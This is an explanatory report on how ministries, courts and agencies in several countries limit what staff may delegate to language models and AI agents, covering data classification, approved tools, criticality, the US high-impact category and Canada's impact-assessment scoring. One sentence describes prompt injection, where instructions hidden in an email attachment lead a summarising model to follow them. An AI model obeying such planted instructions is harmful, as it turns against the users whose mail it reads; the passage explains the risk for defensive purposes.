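# How public institutions decide which internal tasks to delegate to language models

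## The institutions, their rules and the tasks in question

Ministries, courts and international organisations write rules about which parts of their work staff may hand to a language model, an AI system that produces text in answer to a request (the "prompt"). The rules concern internal tasks, meaning work done inside an institution, by its staff or for them. Taking the minutes of a meeting is an internal task, and so is assessing a benefit claim, even though it ends in a letter telling a family whether it will get the money.

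Most of these rules are recent. The European Commission's *Guidelines for Staff on the Use of Online Available Generative Artificial Intelligence* date from spring 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's public release. Governments have since issued directives, memoranda, policies and guides, often adding to earlier ones. Under these documents, whether staff may use AI usually depends on the task, what is at stake and who remains responsible for the result.

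### What a model does at an office desk

The Commission's explanation for its own staff is still a fair description of the basic tool. A model learns patterns from a very large collection of data and responds to a prompt with output that fits those patterns. An official might use it to write a briefing, produce computer code or summarise citizens' responses to a public consultation. With a chat tool, the official enters text, reads the response, and keeps or discards it. Nothing in the institution's own systems changes until a person copies the response elsewhere or sends it.

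An AI agent is a language model with tools and permissions that let it carry out steps itself, such as sending a message or changing a record. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of scheduling a meeting to show how an agent differs from an assistant. An assistant suggests some free times, and a person picks one and sends the invitations. An agent told to "Schedule a meeting with Marc, Lisa, and Darren next week" books the meeting under the permissions it has, logs what it did and notifies the user. The guide sets out four levels of autonomy on this scale. An agent's mistake here puts a wrong entry in three people's calendars, whereas an assistant's mistake only gives someone a bad suggestion to read. This is presumably why the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* requires such systems to have rollback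 controls, which undo what an agent did, as well as human oversight.

The UK Government's *AI Insights* guidance from March 2026 describes "integrated agents" that are built into everyday office software and handle documents, spreadsheets, meeting schedules and summaries of video calls. These agents make it harder to separate tasks by whether they affect other people. An employee may go from summarising a call, which changes nothing for anyone else, to managing a schedule, which does affect others, without opening a new program. A rule that sorted tools by product name would therefore miss the difference between the two tasks.

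### Handing over work and handing over authority

Delegation here means handing a task to a model. It does not give the model legal authority to decide, because that authority comes from law. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under powers from an Act of Parliament or an order under the Crown's prerogative, and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. An officer who asks a model to draft a refusal delegates some of the writing, and perhaps some of the thinking, but still holds the statutory power to decide.

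Between a pure drafting job and a decision lies a good deal of work that feeds decisions without being one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* deals with it by separating full automation, where a system makes the decision about a client on its own, from partial automation, where it contributes at any point in the process, even if only by giving an officer information. A summary of a client's circumstances, for an officer who is determining eligibility, therefore falls under the directive. A summary of an unclassified news article for colleagues does not. The software may be identical, and so is the verb. (Falling under the directive does not mean that the use is forbidden. It means that duties follow, among them an assessment of the system's impact before it goes live.)

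The legal distinction between work and authority holds even if an officer signs whatever the model drafts, because a person still has to defend a refusal when the applicant appeals, and the model cannot. In practice, though, the model would then be making the decision. Canada's guide on agents warns that employees under pressure of work may begin to treat generated recommendations or rankings as actual decisions. Establishing whether they do requires evidence of how employees behave.

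### Kinds of rule and how hard they bind

Institutions write their decisions on delegation into documents of very unequal force.

Directives are among the most binding rules. In Canada, a Treasury Board directive "sets mandatory requirements" for federal organisations, according to a Government of Canada consultation document. Failure to comply with the directive on automated decisions can lead to any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, with separate consequences for institutions and individuals. The directive applies to approximately 97 federal institutions and covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, so it applied to language models without being rewritten. Its gaps include the Canada Revenue Agency, the federal tax authority, which is outside the directive's scope under the agency's founding statute.

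The United States governs federal agencies' use of AI partly through memoranda, which bind the agencies but give the public little recourse. Vought (2025), as director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21. It directs the heads of executive departments and agencies to improve services with AI while keeping strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. It also contains the US category of high-impact use, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as rights or safety. Other offices then interpret the memorandum for their own fields. Kupor (2026), as head of the government's personnel office, did so for recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in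 the Federal Hiring Process*. Where the two texts conflict, M-25-21 takes precedence. The hiring memorandum creates no right enforceable against the government, so an applicant whom an agency rejected because of a careless AI summary would need to complain under some other law.

Australia's mandatory *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025) applies, with some exceptions, to all "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", roughly the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. Much of what it requires is administrative. According to the APS Academy, which trains Australian public servants, agencies must designate senior officials to implement the policy, assign an owner to each AI use within its scope, assess each use for risk, and keep a register of uses that they share with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.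 An agency can meet all these requirements and still have to decide for itself whether to use a model on a particular file. A technical standard accompanies the policy, and the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) extended it in June to cover the design and running of agents.

Advisory guides explain and recommend. The UK Government's 2025 AI Playbook sets out for the public sector what AI can and cannot do and how to reduce its risks. Both Canadian guides are also advisory, though advice of this kind is often tied to binding rules. The guide on agents tells staff always to check whether the binding directive applies, and a department that skips this advice may breach the directive.

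Courts make their own rules, partly because a government's directive to its departments does not apply to judges. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains a rule and a standard, both adopted on the same day. Under Rule 10.430, any court that does not ban generative AI *must* adopt a policy on it. The policy must cover all work by court staff and any work by judges outside their adjudicative role. Standard 10.80 covers judges' adjudicative work and lists what they *should* do. For example, a court's policy must require a label on any work for the public whose final version consists entirely of AI output, while a judge using AI for an adjudicative task "should consider whether to disclose" it. The standard is worded more softly than the rule, but the Code of Judicial Ethics and other law still bind judges in their adjudicative work.

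Finally, internal guidelines for staff are the rules that an ordinary employee is most likely to meet. The Commission's 2023 text has five rules, which apply to officials, seconded experts and contractors. Staff must never give a publicly available model personal data or non-public information. They must check its answers for bias and error, and consider whether those answers infringe copyright. They must not copy its output directly into public documents, or rely on it for critical and time-sensitive processes. The UK Government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* is warmer in tone and encourages officials to be curious about the technology, within its limits. Outsiders may have to ask for such documents. In November 2025, Le Borgne requested the Commission's July 2025 revision in *I would like access to Guidelines for staff*, and the Commission released its guide for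 staff along with others on management, procurement and open source.

A document's title is a poor guide to how binding its rules are. The Commission's "guidelines" contain flat prohibitions, while California's "standard" for judges contains none. The verbs in the rules and the consequences of ignoring those rules are safer guides.

### What public employees already use models for

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent study of actual use. It surveyed 3,362 public employees in ten countries: 999 in the United Kingdom, 950 in the United States, 845 in South Africa and 568 across seven EU states. Overall, 68% had used generative AI at work. The share was 84% in South Africa, 70% in the United States, 65% in the EU states and 55% in the United Kingdom, where the team's 2023 survey had found 22%.

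Most of this use is paperwork. Among people who have used generative AI, more than 70% use it to write emails, and more than half use it to read, review and edit documents and to write or review reports. Staff in social welfare and housing, who use it least overall, report high use for meeting minutes. Data processing and analysis are most common in technology, finance, environmental and health roles. Direct work with the public is the least common use in every profession.

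Employers are well behind their staff in adopting AI. In the EU sample, only 19% say their organisation has adopted it, compared with 36% in Britain, 32% in the United States and just over half in South Africa. More than half of all respondents say there is too little guidance, though governments had published a fair amount by then. Only 8% of the British respondents knew of the Generative AI Framework for HM Government, which had been out for over a year. Since 9% of the Americans also said they knew of this British document, people's reports of which frameworks they know may not be reliable.

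The survey has other limits. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, and ran the survey in English everywhere, including Poland and Portugal. They applied no weighting, so the percentages describe only the respondents, not any country's public workforce. A third of the sample works in education and a fifth in health care, so the survey covers teachers and nurses at least as much as people who handle case files. The answers date from March 2025, and the questionnaire had no separate category for agents. Use is very probably higher now, and the mix of uses may well have changed.

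*Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity?* (Resh, Ming and colleagues, 2025) rates the knowledge, skills and abilities behind several hundred US federal occupations. The average score was 3.56 for supporting existing skills and 2.38 for replacing human tasks. Even in the clerical jobs with the highest replacement scores, people still handled exceptions and compliance checks and remained accountable for final determinations. The study's weakness is that a language model made the ratings from official job documents. Resh and colleagues call the method a prototype and leave its full validation to later work.

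Neither study shows how the text was used. "Writing or reviewing reports" could mean polishing a newsletter or writing an assessment that someone's funding depends on. Telling these apart requires following a single piece of work from beginning to end.

### One grant file in six steps

Suppose a village association applies to a government fund for money to repair its hall. The file holds a form, a budget, two years of accounts, a builder's quotation, bank details and some letters of support. Canada's guide on agents describes a workflow much like the one this file would go through. An agent checks applications for completeness against eligibility rules, retrieves related records, summarises or recommends, and passes borderline files to a person. The guide lists grants, procurement and regulation among its high-impact contexts.

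A language model could take some part in each of six steps, and institutions consider the questions each step raises before they allow a model to be used for it.

| Step | What the model would do | What the institution has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarise the file | Reduce the papers to two pages for the grants officer | Which of these papers may go into which tool? Will the officer still read the originals? |
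| 2. Check completeness | Compare the papers with the fund's list of required documents | Is this ticking boxes, or does it take judgment to say whether a document will do? |
| 3. Draft a letter | Write to the association, leaving the outcome blank | Who checks the wording, and should the association learn that a model wrote it? |
| 4. Recommend an outcome | Propose approval or refusal, with reasons | If the officer agrees, what in fact justifies the result? How serious is a mistake? |
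| 5. Decide | Approve or refuse the grant | Does the law keep this step for a person? Who answers for it? |
| 6. Send the letter and update the record | Act in the mail and case systems | May an agent do this without stopping for approval? Can staff undo it? |

Most of the questions also apply to tasks in other rows of the table. A summary that omits the one strong letter of support can lead to an application's rejection, just as a bad recommendation can. At every step, it also matters who is responsible for the result and whether a busy officer, checking the fortieth file of the week, would notice an error.

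The steps differ very little technically. A model that can write "recommend refusal" can also write "refused", and an agent with access to the mail and case systems could go from the first step to the sixth without stopping. It stops only where an institution requires it to. The earliest such point comes before the model writes anything, when someone must decide whether to enter the association's accounts and bank details into a tool.

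## Limits on information and tools

Before writing a prompt, the grants officer with the association's papers has to settle what information it would contain and whether the institution allows the tool. Rules on these points are among the first that institutions wrote for language models. They are also the simplest to apply, because the officer doesn't have to judge how good the model is. *Keeping data safe*, from Britain's environment department (Defra), makes the use of data with AI depend on the data's security classification and on whether it contains personal data. Staff who are unsure of the classification must stop and ask the official responsible for the information.

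### The 2023 ban and the reasons for it

UK Government guidance published on 29 June 2023 barred civil servants from putting sensitive information or personal data into public tools such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. It also barred them from entering anything that would reveal government plans that were not yet public. The reason was that the government has no oversight of what happens to data after someone types it into a web-based tool.

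A public chatbot runs on its provider's computers, so every prompt leaves the institution. The provider may store the prompt and later train a new model on it, and that model could repeat parts of it to a stranger. The 2023 guidance compared this to sharing work documents on social media. The UK Government's AI Playbook of February 2025 says that OpenAI uses what people type into the ChatGPT website to improve its models unless they opt out. It also says that OpenAI keeps text sent through its API, which lets an institution's own software call a model, for only 30 days. Opting out prevents OpenAI from training on the text, but the text still goes to an outside company.

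By the same reasoning, the UK Government's 2023 guidance bars civil servants from asking a public chatbot to write a paper on a change to an existing policy, solely because the prompt would have to contain the new policy. The ban does not depend on whether a model writes sound policy papers or whether a minister should act on one. Officials may ask how a country measures its greenhouse gas emissions, provided the question does not reveal an interest the government has yet to announce. The same question could therefore become forbidden once ministers began preparing an announcement.

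The Scottish Government restricts the questions staff may ask generative AI as well as the documents they may share with it. *Scottish civil servants told not to discuss policy with ChatGPT* (Villegas, 2025) describes the staff guidance, which The Herald newspaper obtained through a freedom of information request. Staff must not share an embargoed press release or the text of a ministerial announcement, neither of which need contain personal data. They also must not use terms that hint at future policy, such as by asking what might happen if the Scottish Government set the driving age to 12. The guidance's stated reason is that generative AI works "like a giant database", so the question could appear in other people's searches.

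A language model does not file each question and hand it to the next user, and one odd query about twelve-year-old drivers is unlikely to do much harm. The Australian Department of Finance's *Guidance on the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) offers a better argument for the rule. It warns that outsiders may be able to work out classified or sensitive information by combining what staff enter over time. For example, forty harmless questions from one ministry about the same small country could reveal quite a lot to an attentive reader. Staff would find this kind of leak hard to prevent because each of them sees only their own question.

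### Matching the information to the tool

Later rules mostly keep the ban on entering secrets into public tools, but they also allow other tools, some of which may accept more sensitive information.

The UK Government replaced its 2023 guidance with a framework in January 2024, and later replaced the framework with the Playbook. The Playbook bars staff from entering official information into public applications unless it has been published or cleared for publication, which on a plain reading is stricter than the 2023 guidance. But the government also describes AI features in office software, API connections, models in an institution's private cloud, and models that run on a single machine. With a privately hosted model, the data stay in an environment the institution owns. However, the institution has to secure and maintain the model itself, and the models it can run this way are smaller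 than the leading public ones.

Australia has relaxed its limits on what government staff can enter into public AI tools. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* lets staff enter information labelled OFFICIAL, the government's level for routine material, if their agency agrees. They must not enter personal information, material under someone else's copyright, or anything labelled OFFICIAL: Sensitive or higher. *Not sensitive?*, an analysis by the law firm Mallesons, describes the change as a shift from a cautionary position to controlled access.

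Under the same guidance, staff must assume that anything they enter could become public. Together, these instructions mean that Australia has accepted some risk of exposure for routine papers. Australian staff may enter an unpublished agenda for an ordinary meeting into ChatGPT, which the Playbook does not allow UK staff to do. The product is the same, so the two governments seem to differ in how much risk they will accept.

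Limits can also depend on the provider. The Department of Home Affairs' October 2025 advisory, *OFFICIAL Information Use with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, allows agencies to give staff access to AI products from OpenAI, Anthropic or hosting companies that the government has certified. Any other provider must first pass an assessment of foreign ownership, control or influence. Soon afterwards, iTnews' *Home Affairs to unleash AI on sensitive government data* reported that the department was talking to suppliers about rules for PROTECTED information, a higher classification.

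Banning the use of work data can make staff less interested in AI tools, an effect that security staff can easily overlook. iTnews' *Attorney-General's Dept backs Copilot Chat, Google NotebookLM* reports that most staff at Australia's Attorney-General's Department had shown little interest in AI because they had "actual work to do" and could not use their own data for it. Their interest grew once the department offered tools in controlled spaces.

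Australia's Department of Finance sets particularly detailed limits in its staff guidance of March and April 2026, which it released under freedom of information law. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* and Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance* both describe them. Staff may give public tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini only unofficial information and official information that is not sensitive. The same limit applies to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and to the full Copilot licence in "web mode". Only the full licence in "work mode", which runs inside the department's computer environment, may handle sensitive and protected information, and staff must register the use first. For personal information, they must also complete a privacy assessment and consult the Privacy Team.

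The weak point is that two of these tiers belong to the same product. In 2024 the Department of Finance told staff that Copilot in the Edge browser has a toggle between work mode and web mode. One click can therefore move a user from a tool that is allowed to read a protected file to one that is not. The Digital Transformation Agency also warns against confusing Microsoft 365 Copilot, an enterprise product (one that an agency has configured to meet its own security requirements), with Microsoft Copilot, a public tool for individuals.

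Japan's government has built its own AI platform, Gennai. The Digital Agency's presentation on its use, *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026), reports that 180,000 staff across all ministries have had access since May 2026. Gennai offers more than 40 applications and accepts information up to confidentiality level 2, the middle of the government's three levels. Each ministry sets its own rules within that limit. According to a later Digital Agency presentation, the limit is possible because contracts forbid the use of staff inputs and outputs to train or improve the models, and because processing takes place on government cloud services inside Japan.

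In August 2026, the models available to Japanese officials through Gennai included three versions of Anthropic's Claude. A Japanese official is therefore allowed to give Claude some papers through Gennai that an Australian official is not allowed to give it on the public website. The permission depends on the contract, the location of the computers and who can read the logs, and has little to do with the model.

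### New York's list of products

The interim policy in the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) lets judges and staff use only AI products that the courts' technology division has approved. The division classifies each product as private, meaning the court system manages it, or public, and specifies the hosting environment in which staff must use each private product.

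Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is on the private side of that list, described as "fully private", but the Australian Department of Finance puts it under the same limits as public chatbots. Both institutions may be right about their own installations, but an official who moved from one to the other and assumed that the same product name meant the same limits would make a serious mistake.

The free version of ChatGPT is also on New York's list, as a public tool, but paid subscriptions to it are not allowed. By contrast, Ireland's 2025 guidelines for the public service advise against free generative AI tools because they lack suitable management and oversight, according to RTÉ's *What is in the Govt's AI guidelines for public service?* New York can allow the free version of ChatGPT because it strictly limits what people may enter. Nobody may enter confidential or personally identifiable information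 into a program outside the courts' control, nor may anyone upload a document that a party has filed in any court, even if the document is public.

The New York rule applies even to public documents because their status may change. A court may seal the case later, or a lawyer may have failed to black out a private detail. The court can then remove the document from its own website, but not from a company's training data.

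### The tasks that institutions name as acceptable

Most of these documents also list what staff may do. The lists are similar, and they largely match what public employees report doing anyway.

Government Communications' *Generative AI policy*, which applies to British government communicators, lets staff share private, protected or sensitive information with an outside AI provider only under suitable agreements on data sharing and security. It also has one of the longest lists of uses, including first drafts, subtitles, translations, plain English summaries of policy documents for different audiences, infographics, and audio versions of written material. Staff may also ask a model to criticise a proposed approach or look for risks nobody has considered. According to RTÉ, Ireland's guidelines permit drafts, summaries of reports and help with translation. New York's courts suggest using the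 technology for memos, letters, speeches and job descriptions, and think summarising may be among its most valuable uses.

Some institutions go beyond office writing. The uses that the Australian Department of Finance has registered include minutes of executive committee meetings, support with procurement documents and research for a business case on modernising grants. In Japan, the Digital Agency used AI to sort about 38,000 public comments for one bureau of the land and transport ministry. It also tested the agriculture ministry's hypotheses against some 8,000 answers to a survey of rice farmers, and estimates that this took three days where one employee would have needed about two months. (The estimate is the agency's own, and it does not come with a comparison of the quality of the two analyses.)

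These lists help an employee who is unsure whether translation is allowed. They are a rough way to sort tasks because they name activities without showing how much an error would matter. Ireland's list runs from summarising reports to detecting anomalies and diagnosing disease. Sorting comments sounds clerical, but a misfiled comment may never reach the person who drafts the policy.

### Where the test fails

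Some tasks that seem harmless, such as taking minutes, can involve highly sensitive information. The Playbook warns that some AI transcription tools join virtual meetings and silently upload the recording to an outside service. If the meeting was about a planned office closure, the minute-taker has disclosed the plan without writing a prompt. An information test catches this only if someone thinks to apply it to such a routine task.

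The 2023 guidance is harder to apply when the tool fetches information for itself, because it assumed that a person chose each word that went in. An assistant inside office software may search the user's mail and shared folders. The UK Government points out that where access controls are lacking, an AI search can bring up sensitive data that users may not know they have access to. The Playbook recommends reviewing access permissions before switching the tool on and continuing to review them afterwards, which is tedious work.

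Information that a model receives can also cause harm. An outsider can hide instructions to the model in an email attachment, and a model that summarises the email may follow them. Classification labels do not protect against this, because a public document can carry such instructions as easily as a secret one.

The more basic failure concerns tasks in which every piece of information is public and the tool has approval. Legal research is such a task: statutes and published judgments are open to anyone. Yet the New York State Unified Court System considers general-purpose AI programs unsuitable for legal research and legal writing, on private and public models alike, because they may invent citations or get the analysis wrong. Better hosting does nothing about that. The list dates from October 2025 and describes Copilot Chat as running on GPT-4o, so newer models may well deserve a kinder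 verdict on accuracy. But the policy also contains a general clause that does not depend on the state of the technology. Approval means that a product is safe "from a technological standpoint", and the product may still be unsuitable for a particular task. A judge or supervisor may forbid staff to use an approved product for that task. (The policy separately keeps AI out of judges' decision-making.)

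Other institutions have also supplemented their data rules with limits based on the task. At the Australian Department of Finance, the classification of the data, not the task, determines which tier of tool staff may use, as IDM observes. The department also tells staff to discuss with their managers which tasks they must not perform with AI, and it keeps final decisions for people. The Playbook lists fully automated decisions on significant matters among the uses to avoid, in a different chapter from its rules on data. Gennai's draft principles tie the use of AI to the purpose, importance and risk of the work.

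The information test is still useful. Leaks are often irreversible, so it makes sense to consider them first. Government documents usually have a classification already, so employees don't have to make a new judgment. Institutions can also automate part of the test. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Managing access to public generative AI tools* recommends upload blockers and software that detects outgoing sensitive data. No comparable filter detects when a task is too important to delegate, and it would be a mistake to treat permission to enter data as permission to rely on the answer.

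### The grant file under these rules

The association's file contains different kinds of information, which the officer has to separate. The table applies two rules on public chatbots, and it applies the Australian Finance Department's rule for Copilot in work mode as if Finance ran the fund.

| Paper | Public chatbot, UK Playbook | Public chatbot, Australian staff rule | Copilot in work mode, Finance |
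|---|---|---|---|
| The fund's published criteria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts the association has already published | Yes | Yes, without personal details | Yes |
| The builder's quotation | No | Doubtful: copyright, perhaps commercial sensitivity | Yes, with a registered use if sensitive |
| Bank details | No | No, if sensitive or personal | With a registered use |
| Letters of support from named villagers | No | No | After a privacy assessment and advice from the Privacy Team |

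An Australian officer might try to make the letters usable by deleting the names. In a village this may not hide who people are, because "the head teacher of our school" identifies one person. Under Finance's guidance, the officer would also confirm that the villagers had received a notice explaining that the department may use AI on their information. People who wrote a letter about a hall roof may well never have seen one. In Japan, an official could put the whole file into Gennai if it fell within level 2 and the ministry's own rules allowed it.

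If the officer clears all these checks and the file is in an approved tool, the information test has the same result for the summary, the completeness check, the letter and the recommendation, because all four use the same papers. Institutions are already interested in most of these steps. Ireland's agriculture department is developing a system to detect errors in grant applications, and the Digital Agency expects staff to build AI agents on Gennai for administrative work. The agency's August presentation lists screening subsidy applications and drafting award notices among the tasks for which staff might share tools.

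The problem arises with the published accounts even without an approved tool. Under the Playbook's data rule, the officer may paste them into a public chatbot because anyone can read them. The officer could ask it to put the totals in a table, or ask whether the association is solvent enough to be trusted with the money. Neither request would disclose confidential information. Someone would probably catch a wrong total by comparing it with the accounts, but a wrong answer about solvency could lead to the village losing its hall.

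## How serious the effects of a task are

Calculating a total and judging solvency can both rely on the same published accounts, so a rule based on the information used treats the two tasks alike. They differ in criticality, which is how much depends on doing a task correctly and on time.

"Serious" can mean that a task could harm a person's rights or safety, or that the institution depends on the task being done without failure or delay. The rules do not always make clear which meaning applies, and a task can be serious in one sense but not at all in the other. Refusing a housing benefit may leave a family in hardship for a year, yet the ministry would hardly notice if the letter went out a week late. A minister's answer to a routine parliamentary question may affect nobody's rights, but the office has a serious problem if the answer is due at noon and the drafting tool stops responding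 at 11:40. The benefit decision calls for careful checking and a route of appeal, while the parliamentary answer calls for a backup.

### A process that must not fail

Under Rule 5 of the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, staff "should never rely on" publicly available models "for critical and time-sensitive processes". This is one of the earliest rules based on how critical a task is. The Commission's Information Management Steering Board adopted the guidelines on 27 April 2023, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission issues internal guidelines on using generative AI models*.

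Rule 5 is about the second kind of criticality. The European Commission's reason for it is that online models have "stability problems, such as long response times or unavailability of the service", not that some decisions matter more to citizens. A different rule covers errors and bias.

The guidelines do not define "critical". Read literally, Rule 5 covers only processes that are both critical and urgent, so it excludes an assessment that decides someone's funding but isn't due for six months. That reading makes sense given the rule's stated reason, because an hour's outage does no damage to a six-month task. But employees cannot rely on Rule 5 to prevent badly reasoned assessments.

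The rule also never applied to the Commission's own tools, which it reviews case by case under its ordinary IT governance. This exception became more important in October 2024, when the Commission gave its staff GPT@EC, which *Commission launches new general purpose AI tool* (European Commission, 2024) presents as an alternative to third-party products. The Commission then revised its staff guidelines in July 2025. Its guidance, which began as a single text of five rules, now spans several documents, and those Le Borgne obtained include a guide on handling sensitive information in AI systems.

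Other EU bodies have adopted similar guidelines. Kangxin's *EUIPO Updates Guidelines on the Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026) reports that the EU's intellectual property office updated its 2023 staff guidelines on 8 June 2026. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), adopted a policy in April that builds on the Commission's guidelines. The policy keeps the duty to check output and the ban on copying output directly into public documents, but its general rules and list of permitted uses contain nothing like Rule 5.

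One likely reason is that ENISA mainly recommends the Commission's tools, which it receives under a service-level agreement. Such an agreement normally sets how reliable a service has to be, so whoever negotiates it deals with the risk of an outage, and individual employees don't have to guess which processes are too critical. ENISA does limit dependence on AI in another way, by letting staff use it to support the analysis of public data but not as the only method. Staff then have another way to reach the answer if the model is down or wrong.

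Dependence also changes over time, which a one-off classification can miss. A team that has used a model for two years to sort its incoming mail may no longer have anyone who knows how to sort it by hand. The office is then far more exposed to a failure of the model, even though the mail is no more important to the people who write it.

Most of the later rules grade tasks by the other kind of criticality, harm to people. The United States, Canada and Japan each do this differently.

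### The American category

In M-25-21, its 2025 memorandum on federal use of AI, the White House budget office OMB puts serious uses into a single category. AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six interests. Three of these belong to a particular person or organisation:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
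- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services.

The remaining three are human health and safety, critical infrastructure or public safety, and strategic assets, which include valuable property and classified information. The effect need not be a legal one. A material effect is enough. (What makes an output a "principal basis" is a difficult matter, which the next section takes up.)

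Because this abstract definition leaves room for disagreement, the memorandum adds fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Many have little to do with office work, such as robots that could injure someone. Others are close to office tasks a language model might do, including deciding requests for critical benefits, detecting fraud in government services, screening job applicants and recommending disciplinary action. The list also includes translation when the response is legally binding or the exchange directly informs an agency's decision. A mistranslated sentence in an asylum interview could do serious harm, although translation is often harmless and staff guidance elsewhere tends to describe it that way.

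An agency can rebut the presumption. The responsible official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, a senior post every agency must fill, why the use does not meet the definition. Typically, the official would argue that the model is used in a benefits process but its output is not the main reason for any decision. This argument might apply to a tool that finds the right regulation for a caseworker. Pointing to a human reviewer is not enough, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The agency must publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as law and policy allow, and the chief AI officer can reopen the matter at any time.

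Putting the burden of argument on the agency is sensible because doubtful cases then start out under the stricter rules. But the list covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action, which is also the main point an agency would argue in a rebuttal. An office that convinces itself at the start that its model merely helps may conclude that the presumption never applied and write nothing down, leaving no determination to publish.

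Once a use is high-impact, seven minimum practices follow. The agency must

1. test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions;
2. complete an impact assessment;
3. monitor the system's performance and any harm it does;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
6. give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
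7. let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment must cover the expected benefit, the quality of the data and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone inside the agency who took no part in the development must review it, and the official who accepts the risk must sign. Lack of access to a closed model's workings does not excuse an agency from the assessment, because the agency can still send the model test questions and study the answers. Agencies had a year from 3 April 2025 to document their compliance, and must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply.

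Pilots are exempt from the requirements if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt out where possible. The chief AI officer may also waive a requirement, after a written risk assessment, if meeting it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety or would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The second ground for a waiver uses the other meaning of criticality, which the Commission treated in 2023 as a reason to keep the model out of a process. Under the waiver, it can be a reason to run the model with fewer safeguards. Both positions are defensible, since an agency that already depends on a system may do more harm by switching it off than by running it untested for another month. But the waiver also benefits agencies that came to depend on a system before assessing its risks. OMB limits this problem by requiring the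 chief AI officer to recertify each waiver every year and to report it within 30 days.

### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued on 28 March 2024. The earlier memorandum had two categories, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. Agencies had to follow a common set of practices for both, and additional practices for rights-impacting AI.

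The merger changed less than the change of president might suggest. Brookings titled its piece *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, and MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, found that the new memorandum closely follows the old one. The law firm HWG expects many of the systems previously subject to risk management to remain so. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a 2025 law review article, treats both texts as "intermediate instruments", its term for tools that turn high-level principles into structures and procedures that an agency can follow.

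Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines* describes the single category as simpler to apply and narrower, focused on systems that have demonstrable, significant consequences. HWG points out that the new list has notably fewer examples, and warns that agencies may therefore treat similar systems differently. M-24-10 also required agencies to notify people whom a rights-impacting system had harmed and, where practicable, to let them choose a human instead. The seven practices of 2025 keep review and appeal but drop both of these requirements. The loss of notification weakens the appeal, because a person who does not know that a model was involved has less idea what to challenge.

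The emphasis of the chief AI officer's job also changed. The White House wants these officials to be "change agents and AI advocates", according to a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk. They also receive the rebuttals and grant the waivers. An advocate can judge these honestly, but combining the two roles could create a conflict of interest in an agency with ambitious plans for AI.

### The Canadian score

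Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, officials answer scored questions instead of choosing a category themselves, and the total places the system on one of four levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and must publish the final result.

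The risk points come from six areas: data (up to 55 points), impact on people and the environment (52), the project's background (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). The total as a percentage of the 169 possible points determines the level. The duties in the table come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who makes the decision | Who approves the system |
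|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system may, without direct human involvement | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible, short-term | The system may, without direct human involvement | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse, ongoing | A person must make the final decision | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person must make the final decision | The Treasury Board |

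The most important distinction for delegation is between Levels II and III, because from Level III upward the process must also include specific points at which a person can intervene. Other requirements increase more gradually. Staff training, for example, rises from none at Level I to recurring courses with proof of attendance at Level IV. A fourth review of the directive followed the 2023 text, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* gave late spring 2025 as the planned publication date for its result.

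A score has advantages over a category. Two departments with similar systems should get similar results, and an outsider can see which answers produced the level. Officials also have to consider things they might otherwise skip, such as how long the effects last and whether the system works equally well for different groups of clients.

The total score, however, measures more than severity. Impact accounts for 52 of the 169 points, or 31%, and data for slightly more, so the score mixes the previous section's test with this one's. A system with the worst possible answer to every question about impact and no points elsewhere would land at Level II, where it may make decisions without a human. No real system would look quite like that, since one that can ruin lives usually also handles personal data and gets points for it.

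Good safeguards can also lower the level. If a project earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation, the tool deducts 15% from its risk score. For example, a system with 95 risk points, or 56%, is at Level III. The deduction brings it down to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II. The directive then no longer requires a person to make the final decision, so a department with a score in this range can in effect replace the human decision-maker with other protections. Audit trails and a working appeals process don't make a wrong refusal any less serious for the person who receives it, though it is reasonable to reward a department for having them.

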